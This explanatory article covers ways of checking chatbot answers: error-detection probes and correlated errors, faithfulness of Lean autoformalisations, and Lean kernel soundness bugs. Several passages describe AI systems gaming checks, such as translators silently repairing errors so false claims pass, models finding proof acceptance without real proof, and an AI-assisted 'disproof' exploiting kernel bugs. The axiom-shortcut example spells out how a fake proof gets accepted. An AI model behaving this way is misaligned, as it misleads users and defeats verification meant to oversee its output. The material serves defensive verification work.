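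The combinations in the last row come from a small classifier trained on answers people have marked right or wrong. They beat the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, sometimes with as few as 100 marked answers. A company that asks a chatbot the same kind of question every day could build such a classifier fairly cheaply.

A good combination also estimates the chance of error, which the rule for expensive claims requires. In every setting, the average gap between the best combination's estimates and the true rates was at most 6 percentage points. That is accurate enough for the $500 decision, which has a 14% threshold, but too coarse to separate 3% from 0.7%. Stated confidence was far less accurate, with an average gap of 54 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, where the model got only 31% of the questions right.

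### Reading the model's internal state

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect hidden states that occur with false statements.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model was still writing (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025). They had Claude search the web and label each such item in the model's answers as supported or not, then used the labels to train the probes. A probe multiplies each number in the model's hidden state at each token by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to an invented item. The item's score is the highest score among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

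On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simplest probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted for long text, reached 0.71. But the labels were imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some of a probe's apparent success could therefore come from copying the labeller's mistakes.

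Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Gemini can't see hidden states, so they can't run a probe on the model that answered them, but they may not need to. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could detect errors in text from others. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise reports that a separate "observer" model can read an answer and supply the hidden states, even when those of the model that wrote it are private. It did not compare this with probing the model that wrote the answer, so the loss in accuracy is unknown.

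### Errors that a model repeats

All these signals work best when a model's wrong answers vary. If a model has learned something false, it may give the same wrong answer every time and assign it high probability. Semantic entropy will then be zero, just as it is for a consistently correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with these errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much difference this makes. They collected 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 repeated it. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and errors that varied, using four models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC.

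| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied across samples and the worst at detecting errors that stayed the same. Its score can fall below 0.5 because a model's correct answers sometimes vary, and they then get a higher risk score than an error the model always repeats.

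Probes held up best but still lost accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests this is because hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, regardless of whether it is true. If a model strongly associates Australia with Sydney and names Sydney as the capital, its hidden states may look much like those for a correct answer.

Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied when the same question was asked again, while the number of self-consistent errors, in which the model repeats the same wrong answer, stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, the remaining errors may therefore be mostly self-consistent ones, which detectors miss.

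Training a model to give answers that people prefer can make its answers more uniform. Liu (2026) reports in a preprint, *The Alignment Tax*, that on 40% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, all ten sampled answers had the same meaning. On those questions, sampling-based methods did no better than chance. The effect varies a lot between models. On a smaller set of questions, Qwen3-14B's answers all had the same meaning 1.0% of the time before this training and 28.5% of the time after it. For a trained Mistral model, the figure was 1.0%.

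Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run. A detector may therefore flag the first error and miss the next few, which is another reason to keep reading past a flagged claim.

Users should therefore save some of their checks for a random sample of the claims that the software did not flag. If 4 out of 100 sampled claims turn out to be false, the user can estimate that about 4% of all unflagged claims are false. This estimate includes errors that the model always repeats.

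### Asking a second chatbot

A second chatbot could catch an error that the first one always makes, if it doesn't make it too. Tan and colleagues found some evidence that this works. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states also improved detection, raising the score for one model on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87, for example.

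Other studies find much more overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another set, with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

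These results don't contradict the 9.6%. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, which leaves out the cases where the second model is right and comparing answers helps. Multiple-choice questions also have only a few wrong options, so two models can pick the same one by chance. And some of the shared "errors" may be mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found that flaws in the test caused some of the agreement on a "wrong" answer.

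Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 90% of the time on questions with three wrong options. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.3%, so only 0.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. They would both be right on 85% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%, so 3.4% of their agreed answers would be wrong. That is still lower than the 10% error rate of either chatbot alone, but about eight times the rate if their errors were independent.

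Switching to a different company's chatbot may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate.

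Asking many models has the same limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a user who didn't know the law couldn't have told which model was right.

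Even a unanimous answer can be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families. All four gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, but to none of 530 mathematics problems. In one case, they gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. The error rate among unanimous science answers must be higher than 6 in 198, since the models will not have agreed on every question.

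Chatbots that search the web can also share errors because they read the same pages. Yazan and colleagues asked chatbots which investment firm had committed $5 billion to an India-focused fund in 2025. No firm had, but several sources described deals that met some of the conditions. The chatbots were wrong more often than right. A second chatbot would probably find the same sources.

For these reasons, a second chatbot is more useful for deciding what to check than for confirming an answer. In the example with shared errors, the two chatbots disagree on 12 of every 100 questions, and the first one is wrong on 7 of those 12. A disagreement raises the chance that the first answer is wrong from 10% to 58%, which is enough to justify looking up the answer even when the stakes are fairly low.

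## Translating the claim into a formal statement

Before a checker can test a claim, someone has to translate it into a form the checker accepts. For a proof assistant such as Lean, this is a formal statement, written in a language that a computer can interpret exactly. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot confirm that the statement means the same thing as the original claim, a property researchers call faithfulness.

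People used to write formal statements by hand. Language models now do much of this work, which is called autoformalisation, but they often get the meaning wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) reports that a leading translation model produced Lean statements that were unfaithful to the original claim 19.4% of the time.

### Reading a theorem in Lean

Mohammad and Sheikh use a theorem from first-year calculus as their example: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A function is continuous if, roughly, its graph has no jumps. A compact set of real numbers is bounded and includes its edges, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, including 0 and 1. If you leave out 0 and 1, the function f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as you like but has no highest value.

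With slightly different names from theirs, a faithful version in Lean looks like this:

```lean
theorem max_attained {S : Set ℝ} (compact : IsCompact S)
    (nonempty : S.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (cont : ContinuousOn f S) :
    ∃ x ∈ S, ∀ y ∈ S, f y ≤ f x
```

The name after "theorem" is only a label. The brackets hold the assumptions that S is a compact set of real numbers with at least one member, and that f is a function from real numbers to real numbers that is continuous on S. The conclusion comes after the last colon. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every" and ∈ means "in", so the last line reads "there is an x in S such that, for every y in S, f(y) is at most f(x)". This means that f reaches its highest value on S at x.

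### Two ways to get it wrong

The English sentence leaves out the condition that S is nonempty, so a word-for-word translation leaves it out too. The translated statement is false, because an empty S contains no x at which f is highest. Mathematicians supply the missing condition without thinking about it, but Lean checks the statement as written and will reject every attempt to prove it.

The other mistake is to swap the two halves of the conclusion:

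```lean
∀ y ∈ S, ∃ x ∈ S, f y ≤ f x
```

The swapped version reads "for every y in S, there is an x in S such that f(y) is at most f(x)". It is true for any function on any set, because you can choose x to be y itself. In a classroom, the original version means that one pupil is at least as tall as everybody, while the swapped version means only that for each pupil you can find someone at least as tall, possibly the same pupil. Lean accepts a one-line proof of the swapped version, but that proof doesn't show that f has a maximum.

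A novice would probably notice only the first mistake, because the proof keeps failing, and might still wrongly conclude that the theorem is false. The swapped version passes, so nothing prompts the novice to look again. An expert might become suspicious because the proof never uses the assumption that S is compact or f is continuous.

Trying to prove a formal statement catches some kinds of translation error more often than others. Mohammad and Sheikh deliberately introduced errors into formal statements and rejected any statement that Lean's automatic methods could not prove. This caught 62% of the errors in assumptions and 46% of those involving "for every" and "there is".

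### Wrong statements with valid proofs

Experts make these mistakes too. The PrimeNumberTheorem+ project is translating results about prime numbers into Lean. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) describes how AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, very quickly proved an inequality for the project, but someone then pointed out that it was the wrong inequality.

The statement contained the term n^(3/2). Lean treated 3 and 2 as whole numbers, and whole-number division in Lean rounds down, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became n^1. For n = 100, the term should have been 1,000 but was 100. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written the Lean version from the ordinary mathematical text. Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had reviewed it and thought it looked right.

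Tao calls the episode a minor speed bump. The project's contributors would have found the error when they tried to use the inequality in a later proof, provided that the final theorem was stated correctly. He also suggests that a person writing the proof might have noticed that it was suspiciously easy. Someone who uses Lean to check a single chatbot answer has no later proof to expose such an error, and a machine may have written the proof they do have.

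The formal statement of Erdős problem 124 matched a published problem, but many people had a harder one in mind. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of number 124. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Harmonic's co-founder announced that "mathematical superintelligence" was getting closer by the minute.

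In the Lean users' forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which appears in two problem collections from 1997, while the harder one, from a 1996 paper, apparently remained open.

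According to Tao, whom Mindplex quotes, Erdős omitted a key condition from the easier version, so it follows from a known result. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have miswritten the problem. A person comparing the Lean code with the website would have found no serious fault, because the difference was between the website and the 1996 paper.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large public collection of Lean statements led by Google DeepMind, sorts unfaithful statements by the source of the error. Sometimes the original text is clear but the translator gets it wrong, as in the PrimeNumberTheorem+ case. Sometimes the text omits a condition that readers take for granted, such as "nonempty". And sometimes the text doesn't say what its author meant, as may have happened with problem 124. A Lean expert who doesn't know the subject will find this last kind the hardest to fix.

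Contributors to the collection had fixed 291 unfaithful statements by the time of the paper, equal to about 4% of its 7,559 statements. The overall error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many wrong statements remain. Some attempts to translate a problem led people to correct the original. For example, several tries at Erdős problem 978 showed that the question needed extra conditions, which the website now includes.

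### Statements that experts fix in advance

The best protection is for experts to publish the formal statement before anyone has a proof. Whoever later claims a proof cannot choose an easier statement, by accident or otherwise, and others have had time to find mistakes in the published one.

Several major results in 2026 had this protection. Mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem, two famous questions in geometry and algebra. Formal proofs of statements already in the Formal Conjectures collection then confirmed both. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, also uses the collection's statement, with changes only to things like notation. Readers still have to trust the statements, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof to state the problem fairly.

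Software can confirm that a proof establishes exactly the statement the experts settled on. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, argues for more "challenge files", which contain the statement with a blank where the proof should go. A comparison program then detects any change to the statement. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set AI systems a similar task, to prove or disprove 68 of Erdős's open problems in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved since August 2026, so more people will soon have to judge such proofs.

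A formal statement published before the proof can still be wrong. *Erdos 707* (Xu, 2025), another thread on the forum, discusses a proof by Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon, who found a counterexample to a problem that carried a $1,000 prize. Neither knew Lean, so ChatGPT wrote nearly all of their formal proof, which was thousands of lines long. They expected to be safe because the Formal Conjectures collection already had a statement of the problem, but they reported in their paper that this statement was subtly wrong because it also allowed an infinite case.

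The collection's statement of problem 124 at first included an unintended extra condition. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so the proof remained valid after the correction. The mathematician John Baez notes, however, that an error in the formal statement of problem 480 let Aristotle find a trivial proof.

Most claims are not famous enough for someone to have already published a formal statement of them. Timothy Chow, a mathematician in the discussion that Rute began, thinks it is very hard for an average referee to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an ordinary lemma in a new paper, even when the author is honest and cooperative. He suggests setting that problem aside and concentrating on well-known conjectures, but someone checking a chatbot's answer is usually dealing with a claim that is not well known.

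### Testing a statement on cases you know

A user can test a formal statement on cases where the answer is already known. For the conclusion of the maximum theorem, one such case is f(x) = x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, where there is no highest value. The faithful conclusion, "there is an x in S such that every f(y) is at most f(x)", is false here, as it should be. The swapped conclusion is true, so it doesn't describe a maximum. The version without "nonempty" fails on the empty set, and trying n = 4 would have revealed the error in Tao's inequality, because 4^(3/2) is 8 and 4^1 is 4.

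The Formal Conjectures collection relies heavily on such tests. More than a third of its statements (36.4%) support others, mostly by showing that a definition behaves as expected. Contributors also state simpler, already solved versions of a problem. If someone disproves one of these, a definition is probably wrong. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove everything in the collection, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find faulty statements.

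These tests catch errors only in the cases someone thinks to try. A person who forgot that sets can be empty would probably not test the empty set either.

### Comparing two translations

Another safeguard is to have two people or models translate the claim separately and then prove in Lean that the translations are equivalent, meaning that each implies the other. Such a proof is good evidence that the two versions agree if the claim is an open problem, but it can be worthless for a known theorem, because any two true statements imply each other in ordinary logic. For example, once Lean has proofs of both the maximum theorem and its swapped version, proving them equivalent takes one more line.

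Mohammad and Sheikh's definition has this problem. They count a formal statement as faithful if it is provably equivalent to the versions that competent mathematicians would accept. The swapped version therefore counts as faithful to the maximum theorem, although their paper uses it as an example of an unfaithful statement. Their software gives Lean only 30 seconds and a few simple methods for each proof, which probably stops it from proving many of these empty equivalences, but not necessarily all.

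Separate translators can also make the same mistake. Two people who translate the English sentence word for word will both leave out "nonempty", and their versions will agree.

### What automatic checks miss

Translating the formal statement back into ordinary language gives people something they can read. If the formal version of a theorem about a maximum swapped "there is" and "for every", it would come back as "for every point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as large", which even a beginner might see is not about a maximum. This works best if the person or model translating it has not seen the original claim, because otherwise they may write what they expect to find.

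Models can also judge directly whether a formal statement matches the claim. Mohammad and Sheikh compared several checks on statements with planted errors. The table gives the share of unfaithful statements that each check missed. Each check also rejected about 2% or 3% of the faithful statements. The last column is calculated from their figures with the formula from the first section, assuming that 20% of the statements are unfaithful before checking.

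| Check | Unfaithful statements missed | Unfaithful among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement as well-formed | 88.6% | 18.4% |
| Lean's automatic methods can prove it | 58.8% | 13.2% |
| Translation back into prose | 41.1% | 9.6% |
| Model as judge | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Mohammad and Sheikh's method | 10.4% | 2.6% |

One method automates the testing of known cases. A model writes sentences that should follow from the original claim, and others that would follow only from a distorted version of it, such as one with an assumption missing. The software translates all of these into Lean and tests which ones the formal statement implies. More mismatches mean a lower score, and a person reviews translations with borderline scores. On a set of 384 real translations, the method's verdicts agreed with those of experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other.

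All the checks were worst at catching errors about types of number or object, except the basic check that a statement is well-formed, which was best at catching them. The model judge missed 58% of these errors and translation back into prose missed 60%. Tao's division error appears to be the same kind of error. Someone translating his inequality back into English could easily have written "n to the power three halves", which would have hidden the problem.

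The results call for some caution because they come from a workshop paper with careless mistakes. The abstract says that checking whether statements are well-formed catches 41.2% of the errors, but the results table gives that figure for automatic proof. The benchmark's categories add up to 2,132 examples, although the paper says there are 2,183. The errors in the main test were also artificial, and real ones may be harder or easier to catch.

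How well a model judges also depends on the subject. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) compared a judge based on GPT-5.4-mini with human annotators. The judge missed 9.8% of the unfaithful statements on miniF2F, which consists largely of school-level competition problems, and 73.3% on ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. A second judge, based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missed 72.1% of the unfaithful statements on ProofNet.

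Despite this, the first judge agreed with the annotators on 90.5% of the ProofNet statements, because most of the statements were faithful and it rarely rejected those. The paper's figures imply that about 12% of the statements were unfaithful before the check, and that about 9% of those that passed were still unfaithful. The 90.5% agreement on its own therefore makes the check look far more effective than it was.

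Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, had better results from a model judge. They checked 100 of its verdicts on formal statements by hand and agreed with 94. Their problems came from miniF2F and a similar set, so the result is consistent with the low miss rate that Xu and colleagues found on miniF2F. Neither result is a reason to trust a model's judgement on more advanced mathematics.

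### When the translation repairs the error

The translating model can also correct a mistake in the chatbot's answer instead of translating it faithfully. Lean will then accept a proof of something the chatbot never said, and the user will see a false pass.

Gui and colleagues tested how often this happens. They changed a single number, symbol or step in a theorem or its proof, then asked seven models to translate the altered text into Lean. In one of their examples, the original proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the altered version says 2x = 16 instead. A faithful translation would keep the 16 so that Lean could reject the step.

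Most of the models restored the original. When the researchers changed a number in a miniF2F proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the old number in 95.9% of the cases where it was clear which one it had used. ProofBridge, a model trained specifically to translate proofs, did so in 60.6%. When the researchers deleted the reasoning for a step in a miniF2F proof, every model added its own reasoning more often than it left the gap visible.

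Gemini preserved changes to the theorem itself more often, but it still reversed between 73% and 86% of them. In the first section's example, translation was assumed to turn one false claim in ten into a true and provable statement. The share could be far higher with a translator like Gemini.

These were well-known types of problem, and the models may have recalled the originals from training. The researchers also asked for Lean code that would run without errors, which may have encouraged the models to correct mistakes in the claims. A model might correct fewer mistakes in an unfamiliar claim because it would be less able to guess the intended version. But people do want a checker to catch errors in standard calculations.

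A user can detect some of these repairs without reading Lean. If the chatbot's answer has a 16 where the formal version has a 14, the translation is not faithful.

Translating a whole proof creates a further problem. Suppose a chatbot argues that a implies b and that b implies c. A proof assistant may prove that a implies c by another route, even if the chatbot's step through b is wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, address this by splitting a proof into small steps and translating each one separately. A model then scores how well the formal version matches the step:

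score = √(match of assumptions × match of conclusion) × overall match

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. If a translation of the maximum theorem kept the conclusion and two of the three assumptions, and the overall match were 1, the total score would be √(2/3 × 1) = 0.82. A reversed implication should get a low overall match, which lowers the total score even if all the assumptions are present. If an important part of the score is too low, the software revises the translation and tests it again. Lean's result counts as strong evidence only when the match is good.

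On 350 olympiad problems, this method correctly identified the first error in a proof, or correctly found no error, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. The gain comes from the whole method, including the splitting, and the scores still depend on a model's judgement.

### Rules in ordinary language

The same approach can check answers about workplace rules, insurance terms and other written policies. Suppose a company handbook says, "Full-time employees may take parental leave after 12 months of service." A translator might turn this into a rule with three variables:

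full-time AND months of service ≥ 12 → eligible

An employee who has worked full-time for 14 months asks whether she can take leave, and the company's chatbot says yes. A logic solver checks the answer by combining the rule, the facts about her, and the opposite of the answer, "not eligible". These statements cannot all be true at once, so her eligibility follows from the rule and the facts.

Now suppose a part-time employee with three years of service asks the same question and the chatbot says no. The rule doesn't mention part-time employees, so both "eligible" and "not eligible" are consistent with it. The solver can confirm the "no" only if the translator took the rule to mean that only full-time employees are eligible. The company probably meant that, but the wording isn't explicit, so someone in human resources has to decide. They also have to decide whether "after 12 months" includes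 the day the employee completes the twelfth month.

Contradictory rules are more dangerous, because they can make every answer pass. If another page of the handbook bars leave in the first two years, the employee with 14 months is both eligible and not eligible. The rules then contradict each other even before the solver adds the opposite of the answer, so a solver that looks only for a contradiction will confirm both "yes" and "no". A user can catch this by submitting the opposite answer too. If both pass, something is wrong with the rules or their translation.

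An expert can review the company's rules once, but every new question and answer needs its own translation, which a model has to produce on the spot. If the employee says she joined 14 months ago and spent three of those months on unpaid leave, her months of service could be 14 or 11. The solver will give a definite verdict for either number.

Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, and advertises an accuracy of up to 99%. That is the best result, so a customer's own policy may do worse. Accuracy also counts passing a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equal errors, though they matter very differently to users. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right. A checker that passed all 900, along with 10 of the 100 wrong ones, would be 99% accurate but miss a tenth of the wrong answers. A checker that passed all 1,000 would still be 90% accurate, even though it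 caught no wrong answers.

To interpret such a figure, a customer needs to know what share of the wrong answers passed and which translation steps the test covered. If experts had already corrected the formal rules, the figure leaves out the errors a model makes when translating a handbook. If the test questions were already in logical form, it also leaves out errors in translating what employees write.

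Research on everyday language suggests that these translations can be much less reliable than 99%. Xu and colleagues tested a system on e-SNLI, a set of ordinary sentences with explanations of why one follows from another. The system translated the explanations into logic, checked them with a proof assistant and several model judges, and revised any that failed. About half of the problems ended with a translation that passed every check, but a model classified roughly a fifth of those translations as wrong. That model agreed with human annotators only 70% of the time, so the true share could be quite different.

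In one e-SNLI problem, the system tried to repair a gap in the reasoning by adding the assumption that someone was human. This wasn't in the original, but it was plausible enough for the judge to miss. A model checking an answer against a company handbook could make the same mistake by adding "contractors count as employees" to make the answer follow, when the handbook contains no such rule.

### Checking a translation you cannot read

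*Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who claim to have a mathematical proof, says that a Lean expert must be able to confirm that a new formal statement matches the claim. It also warns against relying on a statement's name, since anyone can label a complicated statement "TheRiemannHypothesis". For some famous theorems, the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, have already checked the statement, so a user only needs to know that the proof is of that exact version.

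A user without an expert can ask a model to explain the formal statement in plain words, preferably in a new chat that contains only that statement. They can then look for missing conditions and changed numbers, and ask what the statement implies for zero, an empty list or another simple case. These checks are worth the few minutes they take, but the explanation may hide an error made in writing the statement. In Mohammad and Sheikh's test, translating statements back into prose failed to reveal about four in ten unfaithful ones, and a beginner reading the translation may miss more.

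Not knowing the subject is a separate handicap. A user could understand every symbol in the maximum theorem and still not know that the order of "for every" and "there is" changes the theorem's meaning. With Erdős problem 124, a reader needed to know the problem's history. Formal proof doesn't remove the need for such knowledge. In a forum exchange about AI solutions to Erdős problems (Myers and Asher, 2026), Joseph Myers points out that formalising the work could help separate the 137 fundamentally flawed solutions from the 63 technically correct ones. It would help much less in deciding whether those 63 had proved anything interesting.

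Users can check more when the claim is about their own situation. The employee asking about leave may not be able to read the rule, but she knows whether she works full-time and when she was away. If the service shows her the facts it used, she can correct "14 months" to "11". Neither she nor the solver can determine whether the handbook's sentence was meant to exclude part-time staff, so she should ask human resources about that.

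## Checking that the proof is valid

Once someone has translated a claim into a formal statement, Lean can check a proof of it. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, accepts or rejects each proof. It applies the same rules whether a mathematician or a chatbot wrote the proof, and even if no one has read it.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Lean splits the work between two programs, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. The elaborator, which is large and which users can extend, translates what a person or model writes into a minimal logical language. The kernel then checks the translation step by step. Here is a very short proof:

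```lean
theorem swap {A B : Prop} (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and A and B can be any two statements. The first line is the theorem: given h, a proof of "A and B", we can conclude "B and A". The second line is the proof.

Lean treats every statement as a type (a label for a kind of object) and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. Lean's kernel works out the type of each piece of the proof. Since h proves "A and B", h.right proves B and h.left proves A. The angle brackets join the two into a proof of "B and A", which matches the theorem, so the proof passes. If the pieces were swapped, the types would not match and Lean would reject the proof.

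Longer proofs depend on the same kind of matching. If f is a proof that A implies B, and a is a proof of A, then applying f to a gives a proof of B. The kernel only has to check that a proves the premise of f. It can also check calculations, such as 2 + 2 = 4, by expanding the definitions on both sides until they are identical. A proof may contain millions of these steps, but each one is mechanical.

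Other programs search for proofs, and the kernel checks them. Those programs can be full of bugs, because the kernel should reject any invalid proof they produce. A formal proof is therefore a certificate, like the two factors that show a number is not prime. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing its business.

### Four checks of increasing strength

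A message that Lean accepted a proof can mean several things. *Validating a Lean Proof*, written by Lean's developers for the Lean Language Reference, describes four checks, each stricter than the one before. How strict a check the user needs depends partly on whether the proof's author is honest but may make mistakes, or is malicious and tries to mislead the user or exploit a bug.

The developers classify unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is sensible even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. A model trained to produce proofs that Lean accepts may come across a way to get acceptance without proving the theorem, and a check designed for honest mistakes may miss it.

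The first check is to look for a pair of blue check marks beside the theorem in the editor. They mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem, given everything in the file and its imports. This rules out gaps in the proof itself, including "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof. It also rules out errors caused by accidental bugs in the software that helped write the proof. But the marks still appear if the theorem relies on an earlier result whose own proof is "sorry", so the user has to trust the author of every imported file. A chatbot's claim that its code compiled is even weaker evidence, unless the user can see the output of a real run.

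The second check lists the theorem's axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can add one:

```lean
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem solved : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

The kernel accepts the theorem because it does follow from the axiom. The command `#print axioms solved` exposes the trick by including "shortcut" in its list. A sound proof normally lists at most three axioms, which are standard in Lean:

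- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an object from any type that has one.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as the same, as when we count 1/2 and 2/4 as one number.

If `sorryAx` appears in the list, a proof is missing somewhere, perhaps in an imported file. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof relies on the result of running a compiled program, so you also have to trust the compiler. The two stricter checks can't verify such proofs. Any other name is an axiom that someone added, and the proof depends on that axiom being true.

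The third check replays the proof with a tool called lean4checker. The tool reads the files in which Lean stored the proofs when it built the project, and sends each proof through the kernel again. This catches bugs in how Lean keeps track of what the kernel has accepted, and programs that add a theorem the kernel never checked. The user still has to trust that the stored files are well formed and that the author hasn't changed how Lean interprets the statement.

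A Lean project can run arbitrary code while it is being built, so anyone who builds a chatbot's project is running unreviewed software. If that software compromises the computer, no later check run on that computer can be trusted.

The fourth check, a tool called comparator, deals with both problems. The user supplies the statement in a challenge file. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the project's code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data. It then replays the data through the kernel outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem is the one in the challenge, so a proof of an easier statement fails.

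Comparator still relies on Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox, its own code and the faithfulness of the statement in the challenge. When the developers wrote their guide, comparator used only Lean's official kernel, so a bug in that kernel could produce a false pass.

The developers consider comparator necessary only in high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes. That advice is hard to reconcile with classing all unreviewed AI proofs as malicious. The second and third checks are probably enough for a textbook theorem, because the model can usually find a real proof. They are less reassuring for a claim that would astonish experts. If the model can't find a real proof, any proof it offers will be false, so comparator is worth running on such claims.

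### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel can affect every theorem. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof of "False" (Lean's name for a statement that can't be true) will also accept a proof of any other statement. Lean's developers fixed two such bugs within a week in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already use cruder methods to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator. The developers released a fix on 22 July.

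Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

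Kumar's disproof contained no "sorry", and the official kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the fault as issue 14576. The kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour, by their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the discussion site Tildes. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix, and the developers released new versions of Lean. They describe the fault as a mistake in the program rather than in the logic behind it. Lean's elaborator catches the same fault in ordinary code, so an honest author was unlikely to run into it.

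The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator offered no protection from this bug. Nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey had written in a different programming language, did check the part that the official kernel skipped. But the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug, and the current version no longer had it.

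Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

The episode shows that using two checkers can give less protection than their separate error rates suggest. If two kernels fail independently and each accepts one invalid proof in a thousand, both will accept the same one about once in a million. But the Collatz disproof was a single proof that exploited faults in both kernels. A model that searches for a proof both kernels will accept could produce an invalid one like this far more often than once in a million attempts. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design, so its agreement would have added no evidence that the proof was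 valid.

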